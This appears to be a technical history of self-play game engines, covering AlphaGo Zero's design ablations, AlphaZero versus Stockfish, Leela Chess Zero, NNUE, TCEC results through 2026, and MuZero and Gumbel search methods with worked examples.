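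Another experiment tested the effect of the network's design separately from the way it learned. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same 2 million self-play games. The designs used either residual or ordinary convolutional layers, and either one network for both policy and value or a separate network for each. They then ran each design in AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. Residual layers added more than 600 Elo, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points above an opponent has an expected score of 97%.

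Merging the policy and value networks slightly reduced the accuracy of move predictions but improved the predictions of results. It also saved computation, so the search could evaluate more positions in five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought this saving mattered less than the more useful representation of the position that the network gained by learning both tasks together. Because they fixed the thinking time rather than the number of simulations, the ratings do not show how much each effect contributed.

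In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited the program's power and efficiency above all to the new algorithm. But the two changes to the network's design together added about 1,200 Elo, and the final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo above the version that played Lee Sedol. Though these figures come from different sets of games and are only roughly comparable, they suggest that a large part of the improvement depended on these changes. However, all four networks learned from games that the new algorithm had produced with the best design, so the experiment does not show how strong the older designs would have become through self-play alone.

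### Ladders

Three hours into the first run, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner and concentrated on capturing stones. By 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later played new variations more often. It learned ladders only much later, although they are among the first things human players learn.

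Facebook AI (2019) explained that ladders depend on lookahead more than many other sequences do, and that human players commonly read 30 or more moves ahead. A search of 1,600 simulations has difficulty looking that far. If half of the simulations at each node follow the main line, the search gets only about 10 moves deep. To reach 30 moves, about 80% must follow it at every step, which requires a network that already assigns high probability to the ladder moves. The search therefore gives little help to a network that has not yet learned ladders.

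Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its error rate rose and fell, and it still made mistakes late in the run. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. The researchers suspected that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases instead of learning the general rule.

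Ladders remain a standard example of the gaps in such programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites them in arguing for solvers that find exact answers, which can be used to check Go programs. KataGo went back to AlphaGo's solution of calculating ladders separately and giving the results to the network as part of its input.

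## AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and the engines that followed

KataGo improved on AlphaGo Zero partly by adding knowledge of Go. DeepMind had earlier removed such knowledge so that one program could learn several games. That program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind announced it in a December 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and published the full account a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

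Chess was the harder test of the search method because the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search for at least four decades, and those using traditional MCTS had been much weaker. AlphaZero played Stockfish 8, an open-source alpha-beta program with a handcrafted evaluation function. Stockfish had won the 2016 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament with long games on powerful hardware.

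### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero keeps AlphaGo Zero's training loop, with four changes:

- **Expected result.** Go games end in a win or a loss, but most chess games between strong programs are draws. AlphaZero counts a draw as 0, and its network predicts the average result instead of the chance of winning. A position with a 10% chance of a win, 85% of a draw and 5% of a loss has a value of 0.05. So does one with a 52.5% chance of a win and 47.5% of a loss, and the search treats them as equal.
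- **No symmetry.** AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected the Go board to get eight training positions from each one. Chess pawns move only forward, and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero does without this even in Go.
- **Continual updates.** Self-play always uses the latest network, which no longer has to beat an earlier one.
- **Shared settings.** All three games use the same search settings and type of network. Only the learning-rate schedule and the noise added to the priors at the root differ.

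The Dirichlet parameter of the noise is smaller for games with more legal moves, at 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A typical chess position has 35 legal moves and an empty Go board has 361, so the parameter times the number of moves is between 10 and 11 in both games. As a result, a similar number of moves get a large share of the noise.

AlphaZero still has the rules, which also determine the network's inputs and outputs. For each of the last eight chess positions, the network receives 12 layers that show the pieces and 2 that count repetitions. Another 7 layers cover castling rights, the side to move and similar facts, for a total of 119. The shogi network receives 362 layers. The chess network gives a probability to each of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, or 4,672 in all, and the program removes the illegal moves.

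Convolutional networks suit Go better than chess. They apply the same local pattern detectors everywhere on the board, but in chess a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero nevertheless used the same network design successfully in Go, chess and shogi.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. In the 2018 version, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games, at 800 simulations per move, and 16 second-generation TPUs trained the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In games at one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 hours of training and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after 2 hours.

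Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the four-hour training figure "highly misleading" because of the hardware behind it, in a statement published in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The Go training run would have taken about 178 years on one chip.

### Two matches against Stockfish

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
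|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Elo difference implied | 100 | 52 |
| Thinking time | One minute per move | Three hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |

Romstad objected to most of the conditions of the first match. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, but the fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version used was a year old, ran on more threads than anyone had tested much, and had too small a hash table for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

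A hash table stores the results for positions already searched, so that the program can reuse them when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Even at 8 bytes per entry, a 1 GB table holds about 134 million positions. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second, so it could have filled the table in about two seconds if it had stored every position and none had repeated.

The effect on playing strength is less clear. In the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, Kai Laskos estimated that a table 128 times too small weakened Stockfish by 11 Elo at a fixed search depth and made it take about 20% longer to reach that depth. But those searches seem to have lasted only a second or two, so the table was under much less pressure than in the match.

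Other critics objected that Stockfish played without an opening book, a collection of prepared first moves. Partly for this reason, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, though he did not think a book would have changed the winner.

The second match addressed the objections about time, memory and threads. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*, Stockfish used the same settings as in the 2016 TCEC final, including tables of perfect play for endgames with up to six pieces. As Romstad had predicted, the share of draws rose, from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead in Elo fell by about half. Longer thinking time tends to produce more draws anyway, so the drop in AlphaZero's lead does not measure how much the conditions of the first match had handicapped Stockfish.

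DeepMind addressed the remaining objections in separate matches. AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) notes that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black. AlphaZero also lost some games because it chose its opening moves slightly at random to avoid repeating games.

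AlphaZero also beat Stockfish in a match that started from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final. Laskos gives the score in *Alphazero news* (2018) as 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses, a lead of 31 Elo. Stockfish had beaten Houdini, its closest rival, by the same score in the final itself.

The objection about hardware remained the hardest to settle. Nakamura had compared AlphaZero's hardware to a supercomputer and Stockfish's to a laptop, but AlphaZero used the 5,000 TPUs only for training and played the match on four. Each of the four was about as fast at running a neural network as a Titan V, a graphics card then on sale. Stockfish could not use TPUs or graphics cards, so no single machine would have been fair to both.

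AlphaZero's win in the main match did not depend on a small advantage in hardware, because it also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, which is equivalent to running on hardware ten times slower. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. But DeepMind ran all of these matches itself and did not release the program, so nobody else could repeat them.

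In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, and 98.2% of those in which it moved first. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, it still won 46%. In Go, it won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which was much weaker than the version trained for 40 days. The Go result shows that AlphaZero didn't need to use the board's symmetry to reach the level of a program that did.

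### 60,000 positions per second against 60 million

AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second in chess, roughly a thousandth of the approximately 60 million that Stockfish searched.

Searching a thousand times as many positions adds only a few moves of depth, because the tree grows exponentially. With 35 legal moves and perfect move ordering, each further level multiplies alpha-beta's work by √35, or about 5.9, so a factor of 1,000 adds slightly less than four levels. Stockfish gained more than this, because it also cuts branches that alpha-beta alone would have to search. For example, it tests what happens if a player passes, and if the position is still good enough, it cuts the branch on the assumption that some real move would be at least as good. If such pruning reduced the growth to a factor of 2 per level, 1,000 times as many positions would add about ten levels.

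AlphaZero's priors make its search even more selective. If a search of 3.6 million positions covered all 35 moves equally in every position, it would reach a depth of about four. If it covered only three moves in each, it would reach almost 14. The drawback, as in AlphaGo, is that the search may take a long time to first visit a good move with a low prior.

AlphaZero also evaluates positions differently from Stockfish. Stockfish 8 added up handmade features, such as material and king safety, each with a fixed weight. A neural network can make a piece's value depend on the rest of the board, and AlphaZero often sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of AlphaZero's wins, Stockfish had rated its own position as fine for about 20 moves before things quickly went wrong. Searching a few levels deeper cannot correct an error like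 that, because its consequences appear many moves later.

### Averaging errors or passing them on

In the preprint, Silver and colleagues suggested that MCTS also suits neural networks better than alpha-beta does. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly for no obvious reason. MCTS averages the evaluations of the positions it searches below a move, so such errors tend to cancel. Minimax takes the root's value from a single leaf, however deep it searches, so it passes the largest errors up to the root.

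A small example shows when this helps. A player must choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has four replies to each. The network gives these values, from the point of view of the player who is choosing:

| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Reply 2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reply 3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Reply 4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | +0.075 | 0.0 |
| Minimum | −0.3 | −0.1 |

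If every reply to A is really worth +0.2 and every reply to B is worth 0, then the −0.3 is a large error. Averaging still chooses A, the better move, while minimax chooses B because of that one error.

Now suppose that the network evaluates all eight replies correctly. The opponent will answer A with the fourth reply, so A is worth −0.3 and B is worth −0.1. This time minimax chooses correctly and averaging does not. The network's outputs are the same in both cases, so no rule for combining these eight numbers can be right both times, and the program has to search further.

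MCTS does so because it returns most often to the replies that look best for the opponent. If the −0.3 was an error and nine more positions below the fourth reply average +0.2, that reply's value rises to +0.15. If the new positions confirm the −0.3, the search keeps choosing the fourth reply until A's average falls below B's, and then switches to B. Averaging smooths out isolated errors at first and moves toward minimax as evidence accumulates. Coulom had measured a similar pattern in Crazy Stone, where averages were more accurate early in a search and maxima were more accurate later.

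Averaging cancels the network's errors only if they are largely independent. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, every position below a move may share the error, and averaging won't remove it.

Averages also react slowly to a forced loss, as the search traps in chess showed for UCT. Suppose a move has averaged +0.3 over 2 million visits when the search finds that it loses by force. Even if every further simulation through the move returns −1, the average takes 600,000 simulations to fall to zero, which is ten seconds at 60,000 simulations per second. An alpha-beta search corrects the value as soon as it proves the loss.

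AlphaZero lost only six of the 1,000 games in the main match, so forced losses cannot have been a serious handicap there. Its network could help by giving the refutation a high prior or by evaluating the position as lost before the search reached the end of the sequence. But the match does not show whether averaging was an advantage. The preprint says only that MCTS "may" help in this way, and it reports no experiment with the same network in both MCTS and alpha-beta search.

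### Leela Chess Zero

Outsiders could not test AlphaZero, so they built their own version. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, announced in January 2018. Volunteers ran the self-play games on their own computers and sent them to a central server, which used them to train the network. By June 2025, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, compared with 44 million in AlphaZero's chess training for the preprint.

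In April 2018, Leela entered TCEC's lowest division and lost 25 of 28 games. Its only win came after its opponent crashed. By February 2019 it had reached the final, where it lost to Stockfish by one point over 100 games. It won the next final in May 2019 and another in April 2020. That spring it also beat Stockfish in a different competition, as *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports.

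These wins are stronger evidence for the method than DeepMind's own matches, because independent organisers chose the conditions and Stockfish had improved a lot. Stockfish 11 came out in early 2020, and its developers rated it 150 Elo above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That is more than AlphaZero's lead in either match, although ratings from games between versions of one program do not transfer reliably to other opponents. Stockfish 11 still had a handcrafted evaluation function.

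### A small network inside alpha-beta

Stockfish regained the lead by adopting NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a network small enough for alpha-beta search. Shogi programmers had developed it, and others brought it to Stockfish in 2020.

NNUE uses the fact that a move changes very little on the board. Its inputs are mostly facts about which piece stands on which square, and its first layer adds up a set of learned weights for each of them. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the weights for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3, without adding up the weights for all the other pieces again. Only the small layers that follow need a full calculation, so an ordinary processor can evaluate positions fast enough for alpha-beta search. The network outputs a value but no move probabilities.

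Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two large tests of the network against the handmade evaluation function. The network gained 93 Elo over 60,000 fast games and 89 over 40,000 longer ones. It gained this much even though the search ran at about half its previous speed, according to *Stockfish NNUE*.

The first networks learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated with a search of moderate depth. The developers later began using Leela's evaluations too, and for version 14 they combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Version 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation function entirely. For version 19, released in September 2026, the team used hundreds of billions of training positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

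This history counts against a strong reading of DeepMind's argument about errors, since it shows that a minimax program can use a learned evaluation. But NNUE is a much smaller network than AlphaZero's and learns mainly to reproduce the values of other evaluations, so its errors may differ in kind. Its success therefore does not show how AlphaZero's network would have performed in an alpha-beta search.

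### Championship results to 2026

Stockfish and Leela have met in 13 TCEC finals of 100 games each:

| Season | Final ended | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 | May 2019 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| 17 | April 2020 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 19 (Stockfish with NNUE from here on) | October 2020 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | 53 | 47 |
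| 21 | August 2021 | 56 | 44 |
| 23 | November 2022 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 | April 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 25 | October 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 26 | June 2024 | 57 | 43 |
| 27 | January 2025 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Before NNUE, Leela and Stockfish were almost equal, scoring 202 and 198 points over four finals. Stockfish has won all nine finals since then, with an average score of 55.4%, or a lead of about 38 Elo.

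In the TCEC season that ended in April 2026, Leela came third in the top division and missed the final. Stockfish beat a newer program, Reckless, by 59 to 41, winning its twelfth season title in a row according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela is still close to Stockfish in direct games. It lost the final of a separate knockout event, the TCEC Cup, to Stockfish by 12.5 to 11.5 in November 2026.

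The engines' hardware is also less equal than their scores suggest. A user in the forum thread *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* estimated that Leela's eight graphics cards cost about €20,000, and claimed that Stockfish would play as well on a €500 processor. This is only one person's estimate, but NNUE does have the practical advantage of not needing a graphics card.

### Is alpha-beta inherently better at chess?

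Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's results call into question the belief that alpha-beta is "inherently superior" in chess and shogi. The evidence supports this cautious claim. One strong counterexample is enough to refute inherent superiority, and Leela provided one in chess by winning two TCEC titles in public competition against a better Stockfish than the one AlphaZero had beaten. The evidence for shogi is weaker because it comes from DeepMind's own matches against Elmo and one other program.

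The results do not support the claim that MCTS is better than alpha-beta search. In the preprint, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo, which suggested that its lead would grow on faster computers. But since 2020, alpha-beta engines have led MCTS engines in chess.

These matches don't isolate the effect of the search algorithm, because Stockfish and Leela also differ in their networks, their hardware and the amount of testing behind them. Each network also suits its own search. Alpha-beta with a network as slow as AlphaZero's would search about a thousandth as many positions, and MCTS with NNUE would have no priors for choosing which moves to try first. Stockfish's lead also comes partly from MCTS, since its network is now trained on positions scored by a network derived from Leela's self-play.

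## Learned models and small search budgets, 2019 to 2026

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without human games, but its search needed a program containing the exact rules. Outside board games, such a program often does not exist. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, learns a model of the game from experience and searches in that model instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of MuZero on AlphaZero's three games and 57 Atari games.

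MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in the board games but only 50 in Atari, and later programs have trained with as few as two. With so few simulations, visit counts become an unreliable training target. Much of the later research on the search has focused on replacing visit counts as the target or reducing the computation per simulation.

### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero relies on three learned functions instead:

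- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities p and a value v, like AlphaZero's network.

Each search applies h once, to get the root's hidden state. Selection then works much as in AlphaZero, but each node stores a hidden state instead of a position. When a simulation reaches an untried move, g computes the new node's hidden state and f supplies its priors and value. A simulation calls g and f at most once each, so it takes about as much computation as one of AlphaZero's.

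MuZero gets a list of legal moves only at the root, where the real game can supply it. Deeper in the tree the search may consider illegal moves, but the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. A simulation can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

Atari games give points along the way, so the backup has to include rewards. If a simulation collects the rewards r₁ to rₙ between a node and a leaf with value v, the node's result is

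r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1) rₙ + γ^n v.

MuZero's discount γ is 0.997 in Atari and 1 in board games. If an Atari simulation receives a reward of 1, then a reward of 0, and reaches a leaf valued at 10, its discounted return is 1 + 0 + 0.997² × 10 = 10.94. Atari scores can run into the hundreds of thousands, which would make PUCT's exploration bonus negligible. MuZero therefore rescales every action value to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. If these are 200 and 300, a value of 260 becomes 0.6.

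### What the model learns to predict

For each training example, the program takes a position from a recorded game and applies h to it. It then feeds the next five moves of that game into g, one after another. After k moves, the network's outputs should match what happened in the real game at that point. The loss is

the sum over k from 0 to 5 of (policy loss + value loss + reward loss) + c‖θ‖².

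The policy target is the visit distribution from MuZero's search at that later position, and the reward target is the reward MuZero received. In board games the value target is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so there the value target is the sum of the next n rewards and the search's value for the position n steps later.

No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the actual board or screen, so the hidden state can leave out anything that does not help predict rewards, values and policies. Earlier learned models were often trained to reproduce the whole screen, and could use most of their capacity on details that do not matter for play.

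The original MuZero cannot represent chance events because its dynamics function gives exactly one next state for each move. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists variants that remove this and other limits. Stochastic MuZero handles chance, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous action spaces by searching only a sample of the actions.

### Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games

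When both programs ran 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Its network had 16 residual blocks, compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the hidden states retain the results of earlier computation, so each further use of the dynamics function g adds to the analysis of the position.

In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero in searches of up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in its training. Its learned model could have failed in such long searches, because it was trained to predict only five steps ahead and small errors may compound from one step to the next.

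In the Atari scores below, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. R2D2 was the best earlier program with a large amount of training data and LASER was the best with a small amount, and neither used a model or search.

| Program | Frames of play | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
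| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network. This gives it fresh training targets without new games, so it could learn a lot from a hundredth of the data MuZero used.

Scores differed greatly between games, which the averages don't show. The supplement to the 2020 journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives a score of 28,487% in Time Pilot and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge. That game requires a long series of correct actions before a player scores any points. If the program never reaches a reward, all its reward and value targets are zero, so it can't learn values that would guide the search. Results also varied between training runs. Ten runs on Q\*bert averaged 237,394 points, with a standard deviation of 193,266.

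### How a short search can make the policy worse

Visit counts usually give a stronger policy than the network's own when the search runs 1,600 simulations per move, as in AlphaGo Zero, but can give a weaker one when it runs only a few.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that searching only the most probable moves can make a policy worse. In its example, a position has three moves with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are worth 0 and the third is worth 1, so choosing a move according to the priors gives an expected value of 0.2. PUCT has the same problem in this position if the program scores untried moves as 0. The table gives each move's bonus without the constant c, which doesn't affect which move is chosen while all the averages are 0.

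| Simulation | First move | Second move | Third move | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | First (highest prior) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Second |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.28 | First |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 | Third |

If the search stops after three simulations, the three moves have 2, 1 and 0 visits, so the training target gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The only good move gets probability 0 because the search never visited it, and the target has an expected value of 0.

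Training on this target also makes the next search worse. If we subtract the slopes of the policy loss once from the network's raw scores, as in the AlphaGo Zero example, the third move's prior falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The next search would then need five simulations instead of four to reach that move.

Three simulations for three moves is an extreme case, but the problem depends on how the budget compares with the number of moves. In Go, search may not try a move with a prior of 1% until it has run almost 100 simulations, even if every other move looks equally good. AlphaZero adds noise to the priors at the root, which sometimes causes search to try such a move earlier but does not guarantee an improvement.

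Short searches can still work. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, and it learned an effective policy. Training with more simulations gave much better results.

### Using the values instead of the visits

The search learns more than the visit counts show, because it also has an estimated value for each move it tried. As described for AlphaGo Zero, PUCT's visit shares approximate the probabilities y that best balance high values against a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the priors p. Grill and colleagues also derived a formula for y in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. At the best y, shifting a little probability from one move to another brings no gain, so Q(m) + λp(m)/y(m) must equal the same number α for every move. Solving for y gives

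y(m) = λ × p(m) / (α − Q(m)),

where α is the number above every Q that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A program can find it numerically and use y directly, without waiting for the visit counts to approach it.

In the three-move example, the first three simulations all return 0, so y equals the priors and the third move keeps its 0.2. The fourth simulation returns a value of 1 for this move. With c = 1.5, λ is then 0.43 and α is 1.12, and y becomes 0.19, 0.11 and 0.69. The visit shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and would need many more simulations to reflect the third move's value.

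Visit shares are also coarse. After five simulations, each is a multiple of 0.2. Grill and colleagues proved that if y stays fixed during the search and each move starts with one extra visit, no share differs from y by more than (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of moves and N the number of simulations. For 18 moves, the most in any Atari game, this limit is 0.74 after 5 simulations and 0.25 after 50. UCT's visit counts approximate the solution of a similar problem with a different penalty for leaving the prior.

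Grill and colleagues changed a scaled-down MuZero to use y for choosing moves in the game, for selecting moves within the tree and as the training target. On Ms. Pac-Man, the changed program was much better with 5 simulations per move, but the two versions reached comparable levels from about 24 simulations on, and the changed program was only slightly better with 50. Most of the gain with 5 simulations came from the new training target, while most of the gain with 50 came from using y inside the tree, where most nodes still have few visits. The search settings had been chosen to suit the original MuZero on this game, so they did not favour the new version.

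### Sampling moves with Gumbel noise

Danihelka and colleagues went further and designed a search that improves the policy even with two simulations, provided that its values are correct. Their method, Gumbel MuZero, first decides at random which moves to search. (Gumbel AlphaZero is the same method with the real rules.)

For each legal move, the program draws a random number g from the Gumbel distribution, which is the distribution of −ln(−ln U) when U is uniform between 0 and 1. It adds g to the logarithm of the move's prior. The move with the largest sum is a random draw from the policy, where each move's probability is its prior. Taking the k moves with the largest sums is equivalent to drawing k moves from the policy without replacement.

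The program searches these k moves and finally plays the one with the largest

g(m) + ln p(m) + σ(q(m)),

where q is the value from the search and σ is any increasing function. It keeps the same random numbers g throughout.

In the three-move example, suppose the random numbers are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.0. The sums are −0.49, −1.70 and −0.61, so with two simulations the program tries the first and third moves. Without a search it would have played the first, which has the largest sum. The search gives the third move a value of 1 and the first a value of 0, so the program plays the third.

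If the values are correct, the move chosen this way is on average at least as good as a move drawn from the policy. Let A be the move with the largest sum before the search, which is an ordinary draw from the policy, and let B be the move the program finally plays. B starts with a sum no larger than A's, so it can overtake A only if σ(q(B)) is at least σ(q(A)), which means that B is worth at least as much as A.

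Sampling two moves without replacement includes the third move 49% of the time, which raises the expected value from 0.2 to about 0.49. Sampling with replacement would raise it only to 0.36, and searching the two most probable moves would lower it to 0.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a guarantee is unusual among variants of MCTS. The guarantee still depends on correct values, and a network's estimates contain errors. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which applies the method to continuous actions, likewise states that the guarantee requires reliable value estimates and correct backups.

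### Sequential halving and the new training target

With more than a few simulations, the program also has to divide them among the sampled moves. At the root only the final choice matters, as critics of UCT had pointed out, so Gumbel MuZero uses sequential halving there instead of PUCT. It gives all the sampled moves the same number of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which used Gumbel AlphaZero to design chemical processes, gives a schedule for 200 simulations and 16 moves:

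| Moves left | New simulations for each | Total for each move left |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 2 | 28 | 49 |

The last two moves remaining together get almost half of the simulations, and every sampled move gets at least three. A move outside the 16 sampled gets none, but it can enter a later search because the random numbers change from one search to the next.

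The visit counts now mostly reflect the schedule. As *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero, MuZero and their Gumbel versions, points out, they cannot serve as the training target when the search samples so few moves. Danihelka and colleagues build the target from the values instead. They give every unvisited move the average value of the policy, as estimated by the network, and set the new probabilities in proportion to

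p(m) × exp(σ(q(m))), with σ(q) = (50 + the highest visit count) × q.

The target relies more on the values as the search gets longer. An advantage of 0.02 in value multiplies a move's odds against another by 2.8 when each searched move has had one visit, and by 7.2 when the most visited move has had 49.

This also fixes the failure in the example. If the search tries only the first two moves, the third receives the policy's average value of 0.2, which is higher than the 0 found for the other two. Training then raises the third move's probability instead of cutting it to zero.

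Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 200 simulations per move. They tested all the programs with 800 simulations to compare what they had learned. Gumbel MuZero was significantly better than earlier methods when trained with few simulations, and with larger budgets it matched the best results on Go, chess and Atari. The 9×9 results come from only two training runs per setting. Danihelka and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's original method works well with many simulations, so the main benefit is for short searches.

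### Searching in large batches

Graphics processors work most efficiently when they evaluate many positions at once. PUCT makes this difficult because each simulation depends on the results of the previous ones. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* presents RMCTS, an algorithm that allocates its simulations before it has any results. Each node uses one simulation for its own evaluation and divides the rest among its moves in proportion to their priors. The program can then evaluate all nodes at the same depth together.

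RMCTS calculates the values afterwards, from the leaves up. At each node, it uses the formula of Grill and colleagues to find the best move probabilities, then passes up the average value under those probabilities. Suppose one player can go left for a result of 1, or go right and then choose between −3 and 2. Under uniform priors, going right is worth −0.5. With about 1,000 simulations and c = 1, RMCTS gives the result of 2 a probability of 99.6%, so it values going right at 1.98 and gives that move a probability of 98.4%.

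In Othello, RMCTS completed 1,024 simulations from a single position in 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 milliseconds for AlphaZero's search. However, AlphaZero's search seems to have evaluated one position at a time. When both programs searched 64 positions together, as they can in self-play, RMCTS was 6.6 times faster.

A tree that follows the priors cannot grow deeper where the results are promising. When both used 256 simulations, RMCTS lost to AlphaZero's search by an average of 4 discs over 64 games of Othello. With 512 simulations, RMCTS won by 7.2 discs and still used less than a tenth of the time. In training, it reached the same strength in about a third of the time.

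*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree that adapts to the results but adds several paths to it at once. The virtual losses used in earlier programs require parallel simulations to exchange information. Particle MCTS instead draws each path at random from an improved policy like Gumbel MuZero's, so it can choose the paths independently.

Some paths still end at the same leaf, and a network always gives the same output for the same position, so counting these as separate results would overstate the certainty of the search's estimates. Particle MCTS merges the duplicates and counts the batch by its effective size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four equally weighted paths to different leaves count as 4, but if two of them share a leaf, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and the batch counts as about 2.7.

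To get fewer duplicates, the program also chooses moves more evenly than the improved policy would, and it corrects for this with the weights. If the policy gives two moves 80% and 20%, the program draws them about 72% and 28% of the time. It then multiplies the weight of a path through the first move by 0.80/0.72 and the weight of a path through the second by 0.20/0.28. Finally, it lowers the weight of a path whose last move turns out to be disastrous, since a player who can avoid that move would not play it.

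In tests on board games, single-player problems and simulated robots, Particle MCTS matched or beat two methods based on virtual visits when all three used the same number of parallel paths. It was also faster, though the other two ran in a synchronised form that suits them badly. In training on 9×9 Go, Particle MCTS with four paths per step got better results than Gumbel MCTS for the same number of training frames, but it evaluated four times as many paths. When Oren and colleagues cut the number of training targets to a quarter to compensate, the two methods performed about the same.

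### Allowing for uncertain values

Gumbel MuZero's target treats all values at a node as equally reliable, although one may come from 28 simulations and another from a single one. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, adjust for this move by move. They set the new probabilities in proportion to

p(m) × exp(w(m) × A(m) / β), with w(m) = τ² / (τ² + ε²(m)).

A(m) is the move's advantage, its estimated value minus the policy's average value. ε²(m) is the variance of the error in that estimate, τ² describes how widely the true advantages vary, and β controls how much the policy can change in one update.

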